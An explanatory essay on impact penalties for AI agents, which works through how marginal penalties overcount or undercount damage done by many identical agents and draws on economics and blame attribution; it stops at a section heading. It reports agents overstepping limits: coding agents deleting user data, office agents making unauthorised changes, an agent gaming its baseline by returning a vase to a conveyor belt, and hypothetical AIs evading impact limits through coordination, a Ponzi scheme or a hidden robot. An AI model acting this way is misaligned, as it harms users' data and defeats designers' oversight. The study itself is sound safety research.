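# Marginal Impact Penalties and the Shape of Collective Damage from Many AI Agents

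## Impact penalties and the damage done by many agents

An impact penalty is a term in an AI agent's objective that lowers the agent's score the more it changes the world. An agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as sending emails, editing files, buying train tickets or steering a robot, as well as produce text. AI safety researchers proposed the penalty to guard against side effects, which are unwanted changes an agent causes while pursuing a goal that does not mention them. Most of their work concerns a single agent. When thousands of agents act on the same thing, the difference each one makes depends on what the others do, so a penalty on that difference may no longer match the harm they do together.

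### The penalty on a single agent

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, start from goals that sound harmless: make paperclips, filter the spam in this account, cure this person's cancer. A weak AI would go about these roughly as its owner intended. A very powerful one could satisfy the spam goal by shutting down the internet, and the cancer goal by killing the patient along with the tumour. The usual repair is to write safety clauses into the goal (don't kill anyone, don't imprison anyone, and so on), but the list has to grow as the AI becomes able to affect more. Armstrong and Levinstein leave the goal crude and charge the AI for large effects of any kind:

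U = u − μR

Here U is the quantity the AI maximises, and u measures its progress on the active goal, such as the share of spam it catches. The penalty function R measures how far the AI has changed the world, and μ (the Greek letter mu) is the penalty per unit of impact, expressed in units of u. Armstrong and Levinstein cap u at a level the AI can approach fairly easily, but leave R uncapped. Without the cap on u, a big enough gain on the goal could outweigh the penalty for any amount of upheaval.

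Some invented numbers show what μ does. Let u be the percentage of spam caught, and give the AI three options.

| | Do nothing | Filter the mail | Shut down the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam caught, u | 0 | 95 | 100 |
| Impact, R | 0 | 1 | 10,000 |
| U when μ = 0.0001 | 0 | 94.9999 | 99 |
| U when μ = 1 | 0 | 94 | −9,900 |
| U when μ = 200 | 0 | −105 | −1,999,900 |

With μ at 1, the AI chooses the ordinary filter. At 0.0001, the impact penalty is so small that the AI takes down the internet to gain the last five percent. At 200, the penalty is so large that the AI does best by doing nothing. Any μ between about 0.0005 and 95 gives the sensible result here. That range is wide, but only because the table lists every option and its impact in advance.

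Real designers have no such table. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that someone who starts with a huge μ and lowers it step by step might pass through a million settings at which the AI does nothing, then reach a dangerous one on the next step. Some tasks may have no safe setting, because the mere news that the AI had done something could spread and alter economic policy or the development of AI. Eight years later, Naiff and Goel (2023) still treated the choice of μ as an open problem in their review of the field, *Low-impact agency*.

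### Why the penalty needs a baseline

R measures impact by comparing the world that contains the agent's actions with another world, called the baseline. A baseline that includes whatever would have happened anyway is better than the world as it stood when the agent started. With the starting state as the baseline, R would penalize the agent for every later change, including price changes, marriages and floods it didn't cause. Naiff and Goel point out that the agent could then improve its score by stopping other people from changing things.

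Armstrong and Levinstein choose as their baseline the world in which the AI was never turned on. To define this precisely, they send the switch-on signal down a wire and through, for example, an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The signal's arrival (X) and its failure to arrive (¬X) then both have nonzero probabilities, so the AI can compare the futures that follow from each.

One of their versions of R starts from a list of millions or billions of assorted facts, among them the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. Write V for one complete set of values for everything on the list. Then

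R = max | P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X) |

where the maximum runs over all possible sets of values. R stays near zero if switching the AI on makes no set of values much more or less probable. The hope is that an AI could not grab power without disturbing something on so long and varied a list. (This version of R can never exceed 1, so μ has to carry all the deterrence.)

The formula compares probabilities rather than two particular histories because the world is chaotic. Suppose an AI serves a fickle voter apricots instead of biscuits on the morning of a very close election, and the voter's mood then decides the result. The outcome changed a great deal, but many other small events could have changed it too, and Armstrong and Levinstein hold that the breakfast should count as low impact.

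Later proposals mostly kept this structure. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans write the general form as the designer's reward minus λ·d, where d is the deviation from the baseline and λ corresponds to μ. They report that a 2016 review by Amodei and colleagues discussed side effects as one of several AI safety problems, and that concrete measures of d followed. Krakovna and colleagues measured how many states of the world an agent could no longer reach, and Turner and colleagues measured how much an action changed the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals.

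*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the baseline is still often a world in which the agent takes no action. Inaction can begin at the start of the task or at the latest step, and Lindner and colleagues show that both choices cause problems. Suppose an agent must lift a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. If inaction begins at the start of the task, the agent can save the vase, collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase breaks in the baseline world. If inaction begins at the latest step, this problem goes away, but so does the agent's incentive to shut the front door after going out to the shops. For a car on a highway, doing nothing means a crash. When other agents are present, the designer must also decide what they do in the baseline world.

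### Side effects in current agents

Language models now work as agents with access to files, mailboxes and calendars, and their side effects are easy to observe. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 150 tasks, each with one automatic test for the requested result and another for a particular harm that nobody requested. In one task, the agent must append a second file to a first so that running the script again does not add the text twice. The agent empties the second file, which meets the requirement but destroys the user's data. Frontier agents completed 95% of the tasks on average, but only 37% without causing the harm. These figures are weak evidence of how often agents do damage in ordinary use, because Chen and colleagues kept only tasks on which an earlier agent had already caused the harm.

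*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a lower rate for office work. Across 11 models and 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, each with a trap in it, 15.2% of runs included a change the user had not authorised. In a typical case, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's email, but two of her emails have the same subject line, and the agent picks one without asking. The benchmark counts breaches of permission, whether or not they hurt anyone.

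Penalties reduce harmful behaviour, but their effect on useful behaviour varies. In *RLVP* (2026), penalising specific, checkable actions during training cut an agent's destructive actions by a factor of six, and the agent issued more productive commands than one trained on outcomes alone. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a penalty on language-model agents that do one another favours. Among favours that could harm an absent team, the harmful share fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of favours granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. Automatic feedback that traced broken tests to the exact code responsible did better on both measures, with 20.7% harmful and 87% granted.

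The older formula is also still used. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) score an action by its utility minus λ times its deviation from a cautious default. They raise λ after each violation and lower it after safe actions, which is one answer to the tuning problem.

### From one agent to many

Nearly all of this work is about one agent or a small team, though *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) splits a joint penalty among robots whose combined actions do harm. Ordinary use of AI assistants can also do joint harm. For example, a volunteer might run a small website about garden birds on a cheap hosting plan. If a television programme mentions a rare bird, thousands of people might ask their AI assistants about it that evening. Each assistant opens a few pages of the site, finds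 the answer and reports back.

Nobody would notice one assistant more or less, but thousands together can make the site very slow, use up its monthly traffic allowance or knock it offline for people who wanted to see pictures of the bird. This can happen even if the volunteer isn't famous, because a chatbot may search hundreds of websites to answer one question, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Older bots, such as search-engine crawlers, had already pushed many small sites past their hosting limits sooner than the owners expected.

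The aggregate damage, D(n), is the total harm that n agents do when they act. D(0) = 0 by definition, so D(n) excludes harm from other causes. On the bird site, n is the number of assistants that visit during the evening, and D(n) might be the number of human visitors who cannot load a page because of them. D(1) is practically zero, and D(5,000) may be the whole evening's audience. In between, the damage could rise steadily, stay flat and then jump, or climb early and level off.

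Writing the damage as a function of n alone treats the agents as interchangeable. That assumption would be crude for people, but many AI agents are copies of one model. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, all ran on GPT-6 Astra at their launch in September 2026, each with its own cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). Meta's Muse, a rival agent, browses the web, sends emails and shops for its user. According to Meta's figures in Osmonbekov's *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (2026), more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse agents in the first six weeks, and a quarter of them use the agent daily. That is about 2.5 million agents in use on an ordinary day. If one in a thousand of those daily users asked about the same bird, 2,500 agents might visit the volunteer's site.

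They would also tend to come at the same time, because agents act when their users ask, and many users ask at once. The company DataDome, which monitors bot traffic, recorded 29.1 million requests from Muse in its first 12 days of full availability. Pogorelec (2026), in *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*, reports that the daily pattern fitted user activity rather than a scheduled crawl.

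D(n) measures harm, whereas R in most proposals measures change of any sort, so the less harmful option can have the higher R. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose penalty depends on the mass of its waste. The penalty can favour a process that emits a little poison over one that emits a lot of oxygen. This problem is serious, but it is separate from the one caused by the number of agents, which would remain even if each agent's penalty measured harm perfectly.

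Armstrong and Levinstein warn, among the known issues near the end of their paper, that a series of low-impact AIs may have a large impact through their individual decisions even if no single AI does. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, but they call this a patch.

A large total does not prove that the penalty has failed. Suppose the hosting company bills the volunteer a flat one cent for each assistant that visits. Then 2,500 assistants cost the volunteer $25, each adds one cent, and the penalties sum to exactly the damage. The penalties no longer match the damage when the agents' effects interact. If the site is already down under the load, removing one assistant would not restore it, so each assistant has a measured impact of zero even though the volunteer's visitors see an error message. If the site is still up but slowed by the load, one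 more assistant can delay every request in the queue, and its impact may exceed an equal share of the total.

An agent with a penalty of zero has no reason to hold back, and an agent penalized for more than its share of the damage may leave useful work undone. Both are mistakes. D(n) doesn't need to be zero, because the answers people get from their assistants may be worth a few slow pages. The best number of visits is the one that maximizes benefits minus damage. That number depends on the whole group, but each penalty acts on a single agent's choice. Does penalizing each agent for the difference it makes restrain the whole group by the right amount?

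## Marginal effect, average share and the damage curve

Suppose 100 AI assistants are on the volunteer's bird site at once and together do 100 units of damage. An equal split would penalize each assistant for 1 unit. An impact penalty would penalize each one for the damage it adds, which can be more than 1 unit, less than 1 unit or zero, depending on how the damage grew as the assistants arrived.

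### Definitions

For a group of N agents, the damage curve D(n) supplies these numbers:

marginal effect = D(N) − D(N−1)

average share = D(N) / N

effect when alone = D(1)

An agent's marginal effect is the harm that would vanish if that agent stopped and the others carried on. An impact penalty equals the marginal effect if it measures harm correctly and its baseline removes that one agent while leaving the others as they were. Other baselines give other numbers. If N interchangeable agents together cause damage D(N), each has a marginal effect of D(N) − D(N−1), so their penalties sum to N × [D(N) − D(N−1)]. The penalties undercount the damage if this sum is below D(N) and overcount it if the sum is above.

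The damage elasticity is the marginal effect divided by the average share. Multiplying both by N shows that it is also the sum of the penalties divided by the total damage, so an elasticity of 2 means that the penalties add up to twice the damage. As in economics, the elasticity is also roughly a ratio of percentage changes, so at an elasticity of 2, one percent more agents do about two percent more damage.

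People who build teams of language-model agents already compute marginal effects, under the name leave-one-out attribution. They run the team, run it again without one agent, and compare the scores. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, found that this identifies the agents a team depends on about as well as methods that test many combinations of agents, and takes 2.2 to 11.9 times less computation. When they instead asked a language model to predict how a team would do without some of its agents, it was wrong in 30 to 52% of cases on a Minecraft planning test set. The marginal effect is therefore useful if someone measures it, but finding the agent that matters most doesn't require the agents' marginal effects to add up to any particular total.

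### Three curves with the same total

The curves below all reach 100 units of damage at 100 agents. The first, n²/100, could describe a queue in which each new visitor slows down everyone else. The second, 10√n, could describe a leak of a rare bird's nesting place, where each assistant that repeats it adds less harm than the one before. The third is a step, which could describe a website that works normally with up to 59 assistants and crashes when the 60th arrives, after which more assistants add no damage.

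| | n²/100 | 10√n | Step at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect when alone, D(1) | 0.01 | 10 | 0 |
| D(99) | 98.01 | 99.50 | 100 |
| D(100) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average share | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Marginal effect | 1.99 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Sum of the 100 penalties | 199 | 50 | 0 |

With the same number of agents and the same total damage, the penalties add up to about twice the damage, half of it or nothing, depending on the damage curve. The harm an agent does alone doesn't predict its penalty in a crowd either. A lone agent does a thousand times more harm on the square-root curve than on the n² curve, but an agent in the crowd of 100 receives a penalty only a quarter as large.

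The step curve gives its most extreme result at exactly 60 agents. Removing any one of them would prevent the crash, so each has a marginal effect of 100, and the penalties sum to 6,000 for damage of 100. With a 61st agent, the damage is still 100, but removing a single agent would no longer prevent the crash, so the penalties sum to zero.

An impact penalty produces these sums because it charges all 100 agents as if each had arrived last. If the agents instead arrived one at a time and each paid for the damage it added on arrival, the payments would be D(1) − D(0), D(2) − D(1), and so on up to D(N) − D(N−1). The intermediate terms cancel, so the payments always add up to D(N). On the n² curve, the first agent would pay 0.01, the 50th 0.99 and the 100th 1.99. On the square-root curve, the first would pay 10 and the 100th 0.50.

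No other choice of number would avoid the problem entirely. In *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) prove that if each agent has one fixed number, those numbers can add up to the value of every possible group only when the agents don't interact, meaning that an agent adds the same amount whoever else is present. A damage curve meets this condition only if it is a straight line through zero, like the flat one-cent hosting bill. Matching the damage of one particular group is easy (the average share does it by definition), but the number then has to change when the group does.

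The flat part of the step also appears when researchers assign credit instead of harm. In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) describe three agents that all give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. The team would still score 14 if any one of them were removed, so each agent's leave-one-out contribution is zero.

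### The rising-average condition

An exact rule separates overcounts from undercounts. Write A(n) for the average damage per agent, D(n)/n. Then D(N) is N·A(N), D(N−1) is (N−1)·A(N−1), and subtracting one from the other gives

marginal effect = N·A(N) − (N−1)·A(N−1)

= A(N) + (N−1)·[A(N) − A(N−1)]

The first term on the last line is the average share. The marginal effect is therefore larger than the average share exactly when A(N) is larger than A(N−1), meaning the average damage is rising at N. If the average is falling, the marginal effect is smaller. Similarly, a new pupil raises the average height of a class only if the pupil is taller than average. This rule holds for a damage curve of any shape, as long as there are at least two agents.

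Multiplying by N gives the size of the miscount:

sum of penalties − damage = N·(N−1)·[A(N) − A(N−1)]

On the n² curve, the average rises by only 0.01, from 0.99 at 99 agents to 1.00 at 100, but the multiplier is 100 × 99, so the penalties exceed the damage by 99. With the 2,500 assistants that might visit the bird site after a television programme, the multiplier is over six million, so a change in the average far too small for the volunteer to notice could still produce a large miscount.

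### Convex curves and a fixed first harm

Marginal penalties never undercount on a convex damage curve, where each further agent adds at least as much damage as the one before. Because D(0) = 0, the average share is the mean of the amounts the agents added as they arrived. The marginal effect is the amount the last agent added, which on a convex curve is the largest or tied for the largest, so it can't be below the mean. If every agent adds the same amount, the marginal effect and the average share are equal. On a concave curve, the last agent adds the least or ties for the least, so the penalties never overcount.

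The average can also rise on a curve that isn't convex. Bruckner and Ostrow (1962) call a function "star-shaped" if its average f(x)/x never falls. Every convex function that starts at zero is star-shaped, but Beckenbach reports that some star-shaped functions aren't convex, and repeats Bruckner and Ostrow's example, x² − x³. This function is convex only up to x = 1/3, but its average, x − x², rises until x = 1/2.

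Scaled up to agents, this becomes D(n) = n²/10 − n³/1000, for up to 50 agents. The 39th agent adds 3.25 and the 40th adds 3.22, so the curve has already begun to flatten. The average share at 40 agents is only 2.40, however, because the early agents added so little damage. The 40 penalties of 3.22 sum to about 129, while the total damage is 96. Penalties can therefore exceed the total damage even when each new agent does less harm than the last.

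Agents can do more harm together than apart without the penalties overcounting the damage. A function is superadditive if its value for two groups combined is at least the sum of its values for the separate groups. Convex functions that start at zero and never go negative have this property, but *Subadditive and Superadditive Inequalities for Convex and Superquadratic Functions*, by Moradi, Minculete and colleagues, notes that many other functions have it too. The step curve has it for up to 100 agents. If 100 agents are split into two groups of 50, neither group crashes the site, but all 100 together do, and the 100 penalties still sum to zero.

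A fixed harm done by the first agent can turn an overcount into an undercount. Suppose the volunteer buys a $75 bot filter as soon as the first assistant visits, and that the later damage is convex:

D(0) = 0, and D(n) = 75 + n²/400 for n ≥ 1

With 100 agents, the damage is again 100 and the average share is 1. From the third agent onwards, each one adds more than the one before it, but the marginal effect is still only 0.50, so the penalties sum to about 50. They include none of the filter's cost, because the volunteer would still have bought it if any one of the 100 assistants had stayed away. The convexity argument doesn't apply, because the first agent added 75 and the second added less than a cent.

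As more agents share the cost of the filter, the average falls, reaching its lowest point at 173 agents. Beyond that, the n² term makes it rise. At 300 agents the damage is 300 and the penalties sum to 449. The average usually falls and then rises when a convex curve starts above zero, and the title of a note in *The Mathematical Gazette* gives the general rule: *102.48 The function ƒ(x) / x is v-shaped for convex ƒ* (2018). The designer of a penalty therefore needs to treat damage that appears with the first agent, such as the need for a new filter or rule or a loss of trust, separately.

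### Power curves and Euler's theorem

For some curves the elasticity is the same at every size of group. Let D(n) = c·nᵏ, where c sets the scale and k sets the shape. The slope of this curve is c·k·nᵏ⁻¹, and with many agents the slope is close to the marginal effect. Multiplying it by N gives

sum of penalties ≈ N × c·k·Nᵏ⁻¹ = k × c·Nᵏ = k × D(N)

The penalties add up to about k times the damage. The n² curve has k = 2 and the square-root curve has k = ½, which explains the sums of 199 and 50. The first sum is 199 rather than 200 because the slope of the curve is exact only for very small changes, and removing a whole agent is a slightly bigger one. The gap matters more in small groups. With two agents on the n² curve, the penalties add up to 1.5 times the damage instead of 2.

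If a damage curve has this form, two measurements are enough to estimate k. Doubling the number of agents multiplies the damage by 2ᵏ, so the damage quadruples when k = 2 and grows by about 41% when k = ½. If the volunteer found that twice as many assistants did three times the damage, k would be about 1.6, and so would the ratio of penalties to damage. This only works if the same curve holds over the whole range, with no step or fixed first harm.

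The result is a case of Euler's theorem, which also covers agents that differ in size. Suppose the damage depends on how many requests each agent sends. Osborne, in *Mathematical methods for economic theory*, calls a function homogeneous of degree k if multiplying every input by the same number t multiplies its value by tᵏ. If the damage function is homogeneous of degree k, and each agent's penalty is the marginal damage per request times its own number of requests, the penalties sum to exactly k times the damage.

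For example, suppose one assistant sends 30 requests and another sends 10, and the damage is the square of the total number of requests, divided by 100, which is 16. The marginal damage per request is 0.8, so penalties at that rate are 24 and 8. They total 32, twice the damage. If each assistant's penalty is instead the difference in damage with and without that assistant, the penalties are 15 and 7, which total only 22. The factor k, which is 2 here, is a good approximation for penalties on whole agents only when each agent contributes a small share of the total activity.

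Economists worked through the same arithmetic in the 1890s, when they asked whether a firm could pay for each unit of labour and land what the last unit added to output. Philip Wicksteed argued in 1894 that these payments would use up the whole product. According to the HET Website, a history of economic thought, Wicksteed had assumed constant returns to scale (k = 1), and A. W. Flux pointed out the same year that the argument restated Euler's theorem. With k above 1 the firm would owe more than it produced, and with k below 1 it would have output left over. The payments correspond to the penalties here, and the firm's output to the damage.

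### S-shaped curves

Many kinds of damage probably start slowly, speed up and then level off. The elasticity of such a curve changes with the number of agents. One example is D(n) = 125n²/(n² + 2,500), which again gives damage of 100 at 100 agents.

| Agents | Damage | Average share | Marginal effect | Sum of penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25.0 | 1.00 | 1.59 | 39.8 |
| 40 | 48.8 | 1.22 | 1.50 | 59.9 |
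| 50 | 62.5 | 1.25 | 1.26 | 63.1 |
| 51 | 63.7 | 1.25 | 1.24 | 63.1 |
| 100 | 100.0 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 40.4 |

The penalties switch from overcounting to undercounting between 50 and 51 agents. On a graph with the number of agents on the horizontal axis and the damage on the vertical axis, the average share at any point on the curve is the slope of a straight line from the origin to that point, and the marginal effect is roughly the slope of the curve itself. The steepest line from the origin that still touches the curve is tangent to it at 50 agents, so the two slopes are equal there. The penalties overcount to the left of that point, where the curve is steeper than the line from the origin, and undercount to the right, where the curve is flatter.

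The curve starts to flatten much earlier, at about 29 agents. Between 29 and 50, each new agent adds less damage than the previous one but still more than the average per agent.

A small trial could therefore mislead a company about a large launch. With 25 agents, the penalties total 60% more than the damage, so the company might decide that its penalty was cautious. With 100 agents, the damage is four times as large, but the total penalties barely change and cover only 40% of it.

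### Blame in a team of four

The same miscounts appear in work on blame. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) studies teams of agents that fall short of the best result they could have achieved together. Under its marginal contribution rule, an agent's blame is the improvement it could have made by itself while the others behaved as before. The rule compares what the agent did with its best behaviour rather than with its absence, but each agent is again blamed for the difference it could make alone.

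In the experiment, four agents with weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4 move through a graph with an upper and a lower level. At each scored step, the team gains a point if the agents on the lower level have enough combined weight and loses a point if they don't. All four agents always choose the upper level, so the team always fails.

When the required weight is 1, any one agent could have fixed the failure. Each gets the blame for the whole shortfall, so the total blame is four times what the team could have gained. When the required weight is 7, at least two agents, such as those with weights 3 and 4, would have had to move together. No agent could have fixed anything alone, so all four get zero blame for the same failure. The first case matches the step curve at exactly 60 agents, where every agent is decisive, and the second matches it above 60, where none is.

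A rule that always adds up would have to give up something else. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method of blame can always satisfy all of the following:

- the blame adds up to the team's shortfall;
- agents in the same position get the same blame;
- an agent that makes no difference in any combination gets none;
- an agent never gets more blame for switching to behaviour that gives the team an equal or better result, with the others unchanged.

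Marginal contribution meets every condition except the first, that the penalties add up to the total damage. There is a good case for keeping the last condition when a penalty is meant to influence behaviour, because an agent that could lower its penalty by acting worse could learn to do so. The designer has to decide whether keeping that condition justifies the failure to add up, given the damage curve at hand.

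### Marginal damage in pollution charges

Environmental economists proposed charging for marginal harm long before AI researchers did. A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, sets the charge per unit of pollution equal to the harm done by the last unit. In a textbook example from CORE Econ's *Solving the problem*, banana plantations use a fictional pesticide called Weevokil, which harms local fishermen. The first ton of bananas costs the fishermen $50, and the cost of an additional ton rises to $105 at 38,000 tons, the best output once everyone's costs are counted.

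The government taxes every ton at $105, which brings in $3.99 million. The fishermen lose less than that, under $2.95 million, because most tons did less harm than the last one. The revenue overstates the damage by at least a third, but the tax still leads the plantations to grow the right amount.

The same arithmetic causes trouble when someone uses a marginal figure to calculate a total. Pädam and Ehrlich, in *The Dilemma of Environmental Taxation*, found this mistake in the Estonian debate over whether polluters pay for the damage they do. In a 2013 study, Pihor and colleagues multiplied the estimated harm per tonne of several air pollutants by the oil shale industry's total emissions of each in 2011. For nitrogen oxides, 14,289 tonnes at €2,241 each came to €32 million. With sulphur dioxide and the other pollutants, the total was about €279 million on one set of estimates and €397 million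 on another.

Pädam and Ehrlich point out that €2,241 was the harm done by one more tonne added to existing emissions. Earlier tonnes may have done much less, since plants absorb small amounts of nitrogen. Multiplying the marginal harm by all the emissions gives the sum of the marginal charges, which equals the total damage only if every tonne does the same harm. If the harm from each extra tonne rises in proportion to emissions, total damage grows with the square of emissions (k = 2) and is half the published figure. If the harm from each extra tonne stays near zero at first and then rises steeply, total damage is even lower. Pädam and Ehrlich conclude that the studies overstated the damage by a factor of two or more.

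Their correction depends on the shape of the curve, which they describe as scientifically uncertain. The original figures would be right if each tonne did the same harm, and too low if the harm levelled off at high emissions. The original complaint about the polluters still holds after the correction, because half of €279 million is about eleven times the €12.4 million that Pädam and Ehrlich give as the revenue from charges in 2011. The charges would have covered the damage only if the elasticity were about 22, meaning that one percent more pollution did about 22 percent more harm.

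## What the comparison assumes about the other agents

A designer can compute one assistant's marginal effect by imagining that it stays away from the bird site while the other 99 visit as before. The designer could equally imagine that the other 99 were never there, that the assistants came one by one, or that all 100 stayed away together. On the n² curve, these versions give figures for one agent's effect that range from 0.01 to 100.

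### Four comparisons and their sums

The table adds up the penalties of all 100 agents under each assumption. The actual damage is 100 on every curve.

| Assumption | One agent's penalty | Sum on n²/100 | Sum on 10√n | Sum on the step at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The others carry on | D(100) − D(99) | 199 | 50 | 0 |
| The others are absent | D(1) − D(0) | 1 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Agents pay in order of arrival | D(j) − D(j−1) for the jth agent | 100 | 100 | 100 |
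| All copies stop together | D(100) − D(0) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

If the other agents carry on in the comparison, each agent's penalty is its marginal effect. If they are absent, the penalty is the effect the agent would have alone. Switching from the first penalty to the second reverses the direction of the error on both smooth curves. Total penalties go from half the damage to ten times the damage on 10√n, and from twice the damage to one percent of it on n²/100.

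The same reversal happens on every concave or convex curve, unless the curve is a straight line, because the average share lies between the effect when alone and the marginal effect:

concave: N × marginal effect ≤ D(N) ≤ N × D(1)

convex: N × D(1) ≤ D(N) ≤ N × marginal effect

Someone who can measure both effects and knows which way the curve bends therefore has a floor and a ceiling for the total damage. Curves of other shapes don't guarantee these bounds. On the step, both sums are zero. On the S-shaped curve 125n²/(n² + 2,500), the total is 100, but 100 marginal effects sum to only about 40 and 100 effects when alone to about 5. For the volunteer's $75 bot filter, the sum of the effects when alone is far too high. Any lone visitor would have triggered the purchase, so 100 such effects count the filter's price 100 times and sum to about 7,500.

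An agent's effect when acting alone also becomes a less accurate measure as the number of agents grows. If n agents cause damage c·nᵏ, marginal penalties for N agents add up to about k times the total damage, regardless of N, but the agents' effects when alone add up to N¹⁻ᵏ times the total. For 2,500 assistants, the effects when alone add up to 1/2,500 of the damage if the damage curve is n²/100, and 50 times the damage if it is 10√n.

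### Holding the other agents fixed

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. Comparisons used to judge one agent's action usually keep the other agents' actions the same. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such comparisons as widely used and gives a method called COMA as the standard example. With the other agents' actions held fixed, COMA compares the result of an agent's action with the average result of the actions it might have taken under its current policy, which is the rule it uses to choose what to do. An assistant that always visits the site would show no difference, however much damage its visit added, because the comparison is with its usual behaviour.

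Researchers also differ on what it means to hold the others fixed. *MAGIC* (2026) swaps one agent's action for several alternatives while keeping the other agents' actions at that moment the same, then uses a learned model to predict how their futures would diverge. The method in *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* averages over what the teammates usually do instead of using what they did this time. On the step curve, an assistant might have 59 companions on half of all evenings and 99 on the other half. Its penalty is 100 on half the evenings and zero on the rest if it is calculated from the actual number of companions, but averaging over both cases makes it 50 every evening.

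### Paying in order of arrival

If each agent is penalized for the damage it adds when it arrives, the penalties sum to the total damage because the intermediate terms cancel, but identical agents receive different penalties. On the step curve, the 60th assistant receives a penalty of 100 and the other 99 receive none, although all of them did the same thing. Agents that can choose when to arrive would also lower their penalties by arriving early on the n² curve and late on the square-root curve.

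Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, uses the same cancellation to insure the actions of AI agents. Before an agent sends an email or makes a payment, it pays a toll equal to the amount by which the action raises the cost assigned to its running total of exposure. Chen proves that the tolls on any sequence of actions sum to the final cost minus the initial cost. An agent therefore saves nothing by splitting a large payment into many small ones, whatever the shape of the cost curve.

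The theorem is about successive actions, but the same arithmetic applies to successive agents if they all add to one running total. If each of the 100 assistants keeps its own total, each starts from zero and is penalized only for the effect it would have alone. If ten companies run ten assistants each and keep one total per company, their combined penalty is 10 on the n² curve, 316 on the square-root curve and zero on the step. Chen warns that the theorem does not stop an operator from opening new sessions or routing actions through other agents, and proposes combining the totals of entities under common control.

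### Making each AI indifferent to the others

Armstrong and Levinstein's remedy for many low-impact AIs with a large joint impact is to make each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others. The blog post they cite for it, *Utility vs Probability*, explains how to change an AI's behaviour in this way without giving it false beliefs. Let O be the event that the other AIs are active, and suppose that an AI is choosing between two actions, α and ω. The expected advantage of α is

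P(O)·[u(α | O) − u(ω | O)] + P(¬O)·[u(α | ¬O) − u(ω | ¬O)]

If the designer multiplies the AI's utility by zero in every world where O is true, the first term disappears. The AI still believes the others are probably active, but only the worlds without them affect its choice.

For example, suppose an assistant is 99% sure that 99 others are on the bird site, and otherwise expects to be alone. It scores a visit as 1, the value to its user, minus the damage the visit adds. On the n² curve, the score is 0.99 × (1 − 1.99) + 0.01 × (1 − 0.01), or about −0.97, so the assistant stays away. After the change, only the second term is left, so the score is about +0.01 and the assistant visits. On the square-root curve, the same change lowers the score from about +0.40 to −0.09, so an assistant that would have visited stays away.

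This works only if the AI can't influence O. Otherwise it might have a reason to switch the other AIs off or on, depending on where the zero of its utility scale lies. *Utility vs Probability* describes a constant that corrects for this by making the AI's expected utility the same whether or not O happens.

Indifference to the other agents therefore replaces an agent's marginal effect with the effect it would have alone. This improves the penalty when harm levels off. If 100 assistants all repeat the location of a rare bird's nest, each is penalized 10 instead of 0.50, because the leak no longer counts as something the other 99 would have caused anyway. But the calculation misses harm that needs several agents. No assistant could crash the site alone, so none is penalized for the crash, and a limit on each agent's impact when alone would let all 100 onto the site.

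### Alice, Bob and the laser

Armstrong and Levinstein give an example of a joint effect that is missed when each agent's impact is measured as if it acted alone, though they present this as an advantage. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and a laser could deflect it if someone supplied the right coordinates. A single low-impact AI would refuse to help, since saving the planet is a very large impact. They therefore propose two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice supplies the x-coordinate and has low impact assuming Bob is off, while Bob supplies the y-coordinate and has low impact assuming Alice is off. Without a y-coordinate the laser would miss, so Alice can output the correct x-coordinate and still count as low impact. Bob reasons the same way, and the laser hits the asteroid.

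If deflecting the asteroid counts as an impact of 100, then D(1) = 0 and D(2) = 100. If each AI expected the other to help, its marginal effect would be 100, so a marginal penalty would stop both. Each AI's effect when acting alone is zero. These numbers would be the same if the laser were aimed at a city instead of the asteroid.

Armstrong and Levinstein argue that Alice would still not escape or hide something dangerous in the coordinates. That is reasonable for harms Alice could do without Bob, but it gives no protection against harms that need both. In the laser example, ignoring the other AI allows a large joint impact, yet a few pages later they offer the same device as a way to prevent one. It can do both because a laser that needs two coordinates has a different damage curve from a secret that any one AI could leak.

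Readers objected to an earlier version of the example in the blog post *high impact from low impact*. One pointed out that an AI would surely give some probability to the y-coordinate arriving by another route. Another noticed that each AI would plan for a world in which the asteroid hits. For example, it could run a Ponzi scheme to buy computing hardware, taking money only from people who wouldn't ask for it back before the impact. Pretending that another agent is absent also changes the AI's expectations about everything that agent would have affected.

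The arrangement fails if the AIs can see each other. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine two robots that notice each other but have to act as if they were alone, and conclude that their behaviour would probably become undefined. In the formula above, this could happen if an AI is certain of O, because P(¬O) is then zero and every action has the same score. Assistants on a public website are more like the robots than like two sealed-off computers, because a very slow page is already evidence that many others are using it.

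Limiting impact only in a hypothetical world creates another danger. *High impact from low impact continued* points out that Alice could build a robot that supplies the right coordinate if Bob is off and does something else entirely if Bob is on.

### How published baselines treat other agents

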